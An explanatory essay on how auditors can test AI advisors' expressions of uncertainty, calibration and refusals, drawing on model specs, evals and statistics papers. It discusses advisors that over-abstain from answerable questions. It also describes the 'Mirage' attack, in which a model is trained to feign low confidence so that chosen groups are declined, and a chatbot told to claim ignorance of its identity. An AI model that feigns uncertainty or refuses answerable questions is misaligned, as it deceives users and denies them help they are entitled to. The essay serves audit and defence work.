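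OpenAI gave detailed guidance on uncertainty in the October 2025 version of its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Models should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could cost money or injure someone. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. A confident right answer
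2. A hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. A hedged wrong answer
5. A confident wrong answer

OpenAI wants models to express uncertain quantities with round numbers, words such as "about", and sometimes a range. One of its examples is the question of how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age. "Over 100" and "100-150" are both acceptable answers, but "127" isn't. OpenAI doesn't want models to give percentages or confidence intervals unless someone asks for them.

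In another example, similar to the nurse's question, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the drug. OpenAI counts both a guess of ibuprofen and a flat "I can't answer that" as violations.

OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only when the model is chatting with a person. If other software will read the output, the model should proceed despite some ambiguity. A model filling in a "dose" field for hospital software might therefore guess, even if it would ask a nurse in a chat window for clarification. An auditor should test both settings.

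OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". In October, OpenAI announced a version organized around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases.

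Anthropic's standard is more general. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that Claude models should be "calibrated", which means acknowledging uncertainty or ignorance when it's relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than they have. It also treats unhelpfulness as a real downside that is never automatically safe, and counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later version.

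Neither the 2025 spec nor the constitution states how sure a model must be before it gives a dose, how often its ranges may miss the true value, or how many answerable questions it may decline, so an auditor has no number to test against. OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle how sure the model must be either. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 1, no answer 0, and a hedged wrong answer −k. Any positive k fits the ranking, but the model should answer whenever it is more than 20% sure if k is 1/4, and only when it is more than 90% sure if k is 9.

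Anthropic accepts this kind of vagueness deliberately. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, though they acknowledge that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate. They think rules make the most sense where errors would do serious harm. Drug dosing is such a case, so a hospital that buys an advisor will have to write its own limits.

### OpenAI's own test

OpenAI tests its models against the spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a set of 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a note on what would count as complying. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

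| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe report that newer models do better on honesty and transparency, but they give no separate figure for expressing uncertainty. Their test is too coarse to produce a reliable one. It averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and even a model that passed three out of three could have a failure rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts are also simple, everyday ones, not designed to trick the model.

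The highest-scoring model is also the grader, which may have raised its score a little, although people checked the scoring notes against sample replies. *SpecEval* (2025), a similar test, mainly uses the same model as both candidate and judge, to measure whether a company's products are consistent with each other. This method would be weak for auditing uncertainty, because a model that fails to detect a missing weight when answering may also fail to detect it when grading.

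An auditor can't measure calibration by grading replies one at a time. A reply of "$18,000 to $22,000, with 90% confidence" may look sensible, but to check the 90%, the auditor has to see how often the true value falls within the stated range across many such replies.

### The same question with and without the weight

An auditor could test a dose advisor against the FDA label for injected acetaminophen by writing 100 patient cases and making two versions of each. The versions are identical except that one gives the patient's weight and the other gives the room number instead, which keeps them equally long and detailed.

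The table shows an invented set of results.

| Weight given | Weight missing | Pairs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose | Asks for the weight or gives the full formula | 70 | Pass |
| Right dose | Gives a dose | 20 | Misses the gap |
| Declines | Asks or declines | 8 | Over-abstains |
| Declines | Gives a dose | 2 | Fails on both |

This advisor gave a dose without being given a weight 22 times and withheld a dose it could have calculated 10 times. If the auditor had used only the incomplete questions, the advisor would have scored 78%. An advisor that declined 78% of all questions at random would get the same score, but it would pass only about 17% of the pairs (0.78 × 0.22).

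For drug doses, an auditor could reasonably fail the advisor for giving even one dose without knowing the patient's weight. If the advisor makes no such mistake in 100 pairs, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That limit assumes the 100 cases are typical of what nurses ask, so 100 rewordings of one case would be much weaker evidence.

The auditor should add some questions for which the exact weight doesn't matter. A nurse might say only that a 16-year-old weighs more than 60 kg. The label's dose is then 1,000 mg every six hours, whatever the exact figure. An advisor that still asks for the exact weight has learned to ask for weights without checking whether the dose depends on them.

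### One step further from the tested cases

The advisor may have every input and still be outside the domain in which anyone has validated it. To test this case, the auditor can start with an ordinary question and move step by step away from the validated conditions.

Suppose a company has checked its cost advisor on renovations of houses from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet. The auditor asks for a 90% range for the same renovation at five house sizes. The auditor has to ask for the range explicitly, because a model that follows OpenAI's 2025 guidance won't state its confidence unprompted. The table gives the half-width of each range as a percentage of the estimate, for two invented advisors.

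| Floor area, square feet | First advisor | Second advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±15% | ±15% |
| 3,000 | ±17% | ±15% |
| 4,500 | ±28% | ±14% |
| 7,000 | ±50% | ±15% |
| 12,000 | Declines | ±13% |

The second advisor fails because it becomes slightly more confident as it moves away from its evidence. An advisor would also fail if it declined at 7,000 square feet and then gave a narrow range at 12,000. Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the auditor should ask each question perhaps 20 times and compare the medians.

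This test doesn't require anyone to know what a 12,000-square-foot renovation would cost, so it would also work for a component at temperatures that no laboratory has tried. It can expose a bad advisor, but passing it doesn't prove that an advisor is good. The first advisor's ranges widen as they should, yet ±50% might still be far too narrow at 7,000 square feet.

### Questions it ought to answer

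An advisor could do well on all the tests so far by declining too often, so the audit also needs questions that it should answer. The best ones look risky but aren't. For example, a dosing question might mention a child and an earlier overdose but give every fact that the drug label requires, or a question about a simple repair might include a page of irrelevant complaints about the last builder. Some questions should fall just inside the limits of the validated domain.

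Someone also has to confirm that these questions can be answered. The auditor could give them to several pharmacists or cost surveyors, with only the information the advisor gets, and keep the questions on which the experts agree.

Before seeing any results, the buyer should set a limit on how often the advisor may decline questions it should answer. If the limit is 5% and the advisor declines 12 of 100 such questions, it fails, because an advisor with a true rate of 5% would decline 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time. Declining 7 of 100 would be weak evidence that the advisor exceeds the limit, so the auditor should then ask more questions.

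Auditors should count a reply as a refusal if it asks for information already in the question or gives a range too wide for anyone to use.

### Counting the misses

An auditor needs real outcomes to check ranges. Suppose an advisor gave 200 cost ranges with a claimed coverage of 95%, but only 180 of them (90%) contained the final bill. The auditor then has to work out whether the shortfall is due to chance or the claim is false.

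If the claim were true, the expected number of hits would be 190. The standard error of the coverage would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 1.54 percentage points

The result is 5 percentage points below the claimed coverage, or about 3.2 standard errors. If the claim were true, the chance of 20 or more misses would be about 0.27% by exact calculation, so the auditor can reject the claim with some confidence. The true coverage is probably between 85% and 93%.

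The number of ranges matters as much as the percentage. With 18 hits out of 20, coverage would again be 90%, but an advisor whose true coverage was 95% would score that low or lower 26% of the time. These calculations also assume that the jobs are independent. If 50 of the 200 were flats in the same building and the price of copper pipe rose, the advisor could have missed on all 50 for that one reason, and the evidence against it would be weaker than it looks.

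Suppose a different advisor scores 189 out of 200, or 94.5%. That is only a third of a standard error below the claim, and most auditors would pass it. The results look different if auditors split the jobs by the age of the house.

| | Ranges | Contained the bill | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built since 1940 | 170 | 166 | 97.6% |
| Built before 1940 | 30 | 23 | 76.7% |
| All | 200 | 189 | 94.5% |

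For the older houses, the advisor's hit rate is 4.6 standard errors below the expected rate. If the expected rate were correct, the exact chance of 7 or more misses in 30 would be about 1 in 1,700.

An auditor who tests many subgroups is likely to find one that fails by chance. With 20 separate groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual precaution is to name the groups in advance and divide the 5% among them, so that each is tested at 0.25%. The old houses would still fail at that threshold. Small groups are harder to judge, because at least one miss in five jobs would happen 23% of the time even if the claim were true. If a group is too small to test, the auditor should say so in the report and not use the overall figure for that group.

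Each row of a table like this also needs an answer rate, because an advisor might reach 95% on old houses by declining to answer for nine in ten of them.

### Who gets declined

The curve of error against answer rate is also an average, so the benefit of declining hard cases may not reach everyone.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested models on five image and text datasets in which some groups of cases were harder than others. For example, a network that learns hair color from photographs of celebrities may associate blond hair with women and do badly on blond men. Letting the models decline their least confident cases raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell.

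To see how that can happen, we can give each answer a margin. Its size is the model's confidence, and its sign is positive if the answer is right and negative if it's wrong. The model declines when the margin's size is below 1. We assume that margins in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average margin | Accuracy, answering everything | Accuracy after declining | Answer rate |
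|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the minority group, the model is wrong more often than right, and its wrong answers tend to be the confident ones. Declining removes the answers the model is least sure of, nearly half of which were right, and keeps the confident mistakes, so people in this group get fewer answers and a larger share of them are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric margin curves, including this one, declining helps a group if the model is right more than half the time on it and hurts the group if the model is right less often than that. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before any declining, declining helped every group.

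Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with numerical predictions in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*. The model declines when it predicts a large error, which causes problems if it learned to predict its errors mostly from the majority. Suppose an advisor's errors on four timber houses would be $1,000, $2,000, $8,000 and $9,000, but it predicts errors of $6,000, $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000, respectively. If it answers for all four, the average error is $5,000. If it declines whenever it predicts an error above $4,000, it answers only for the two houses with the largest errors, and the average rises to $8,500.

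Shah and colleagues propose that as a system declines more, its accuracy should improve for every subgroup. An auditor can test this by running the advisor at several cutoffs and checking whether the error in each group falls as the cutoff gets stricter. The test requires the estimates that the advisor withheld, which the company would have to supply.

Neither paper studied chatbots, so an auditor can't assume that the same groups will suffer. But the auditor still needs to compare both the answer rate and the accuracy for each group.

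### Refusals in disguise

The refusals discussed so far have been sincere, but a company may have its own reasons for turning some people away, and "the system isn't sure" is a convenient excuse.

Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that this is technically easy. In an attack they call Mirage, a dishonest company trains its model to report low confidence for a chosen kind of case, such as loan applicants from one district, while still predicting the right outcome. The company then declines to decide whenever confidence is below 80%, which looks like a neutral rule. The model looks highly accurate, and every refusal seems to follow from the rule.

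If a model's confidence is 60% for applicants from the district but its predictions for them are right 95% of the time, someone may have deliberately lowered its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues therefore have an auditor compare confidence with accuracy on a reference set of cases. A company could cheat by showing the auditor different confidence scores from the ones it uses, so they add a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the company prove the scores came from its actual model without revealing the model.

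The auditor can detect the problem only if the reference set includes the people the company is targeting. Underconfidence doesn't prove malice, since a model can be underconfident without anyone intending it. The method checks for confidence that somebody has altered, so it can't catch a company that instructs its chatbot to decline.

That simpler trick matters more for chatbots, because developers let businesses partly control which questions the model declines. Askell and colleagues let a business tell Claude not to answer certain questions, but don't let it make Claude deceive users in ways that could harm them. OpenAI went further in 2025 with an example in which a business tells a chatbot to claim ignorance if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks "I'm not sure" as the compliant reply. The example concerns only the chatbot's identity, and OpenAI warns that misleading people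 may break its usage policies. Still, an auditor can't assume that every "I'm not sure" means the chatbot lacks evidence.

An outside auditor can look for disguised refusals by sending pairs of questions that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. Suppose the auditor sends 200 loan questions twice, with the same income and debts but a different district. The advisor declines only the first district's version in 24 pairs and only the second's in 6. In the other 170, it answers both or declines both. If the district made no difference, the 30 pairs with different outcomes should split about 15 to 15, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in about one in 700 audits. The company would then have to explain what information its system has about one district but lacks about the other.

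### Why an audit expires

An audit describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Companies replace models often and also change how existing ones run. They may store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory (quantization), or change its temperature, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how changes in precision and temperature affect conformal guarantees. They tested eight small language models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, running each model in 12 setups that combined three levels of precision with four temperatures. Conformal prediction gives a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. For one setup on a set of hard exam questions, coverage was 90.2% when the researchers had calibrated on that same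 setup. When they had calibrated on one of the other 11, with the same models and kind of question, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the developer has used its past errors to decide to include every option above 25%. The set then contains the first two. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. Only the first option now passes the cutoff, so if the second is correct, the set no longer contains the answer.

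The damage was worst at low temperatures. The same change could ruin coverage for one model and barely affect another, or even make the sets too cautious, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for every setup the company might use and then applying the most cautious cutoff, which protects against all of those setups but makes the sets larger. The study covers models with up to about 7 billion parameters and a wide range of temperatures, and it doesn't test numerical ranges, so the drop could be smaller for a commercial cost advisor. The principle still applies to numbers, because past errors help predict new ones only if the same system produces both.

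Changes like these are routine. OpenAI later disclosed that in January 2026 it had reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasons on two ChatGPT settings and, by accident, on a third. It restored the third setting on February 4. In March it updated another model to use fewer unnecessary caveats, a behavior that an audit of uncertainty measures. It also switches some paying users to a smaller model when they reach their usage limits, so a person could ask about one dose in the morning and another in the afternoon and get replies from different models.

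A company can't repeat a full audit after every change, but it can rerun the paired and stepwise questions in an hour, since they need no real outcomes. It should keep some of these questions secret, because later models may otherwise see them in training.

### Waiting for the bills

Coverage is harder to keep up to date. If renovations take nine months, this month's bills test the ranges an advisor gave nine months ago, perhaps with a model the company has since replaced.

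Early results can also mislead, because simple jobs finish first. Suppose that six months after an advisor gave its 200 ranges, 120 of the jobs are complete and 116 of their ranges contained the bill. Coverage is then 97%, above the promised 95%. The other 80 jobs are more complicated, and only 64 of their ranges end up containing the bill. The final coverage is 180 out of 200, or 90%, which fails the audit. An auditor should therefore wait for every job in a batch to finish, or at least report how many are unfinished.

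Delay also weakens adaptive conformal inference, which widens an advisor's ranges after a miss and narrows them after a hit. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied outcomes that arrive τ steps late. With a delay of five steps, the setting for the sixth range depends on the result of the first, the seventh on the second, and so on. The advisor in effect runs five separate correction processes, each updated only a fifth as often.

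This weakens the long-run guarantee. Each process receives only T/τ of the T outcomes, where τ is the delay, so the margin around the promised miss rate grows from about 1/(γT) to about τ/(γT), where γ is the step size. For 1,000 questions and a step size of 0.05, a delay of ten widens the margin from 2 percentage points to 20, so the actual miss rate could be as high as 30% when the promised rate is 10%.

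Whether a delay does harm depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. If a rise in building costs affects an advisor's errors for about two years, a bill that arrives after six months is still useful, and the ratio is 0.25. If prices swing every two months, the same six-month delay gives a ratio of 3, and the bill reflects outdated conditions. In their simulations, the ratio explained performance well when errors faded gradually, but less well when the spread of errors kept changing or conditions switched between distinct states. An auditor could estimate the ratio from the advisor's record and use it to judge how much last year's coverage indicates about this year's.

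### Testing from outside

Outside groups can run most of these tests without the developer's help. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading public chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies by hand. Their five criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits, and whether it gave materially the same answer each time.

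Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures as current, and in a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent from one time to another. Several also gave a single answer to questions whose answer differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. This is a milder version of the nurse's problem, because the user hasn't said where they live and the chatbot answers as if it didn't matter.

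Asking the same questions every day helps catch unannounced changes that a one-day test would miss, but it does less to broaden the evidence. Ten weeks of daily testing yields 1,540 replies from each chatbot to the same 22 questions, most of which didn't ask for an estimate or a range. A group auditing numerical advice could keep Full Fact's daily schedule and use paired questions about doses and costs.

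Outsiders can't see the estimates an advisor withheld or the confidence behind them, so they can't run Shah and colleagues' test or check for tampering as *Confidential Guardian* proposes. Full Fact notes that the head of Microsoft AI has said there is broad agreement that independent auditors should have access to companies' systems. A hospital can act before auditors get that access by requiring, as a condition of purchase, that the seller share the withheld estimates and report every change to the model.
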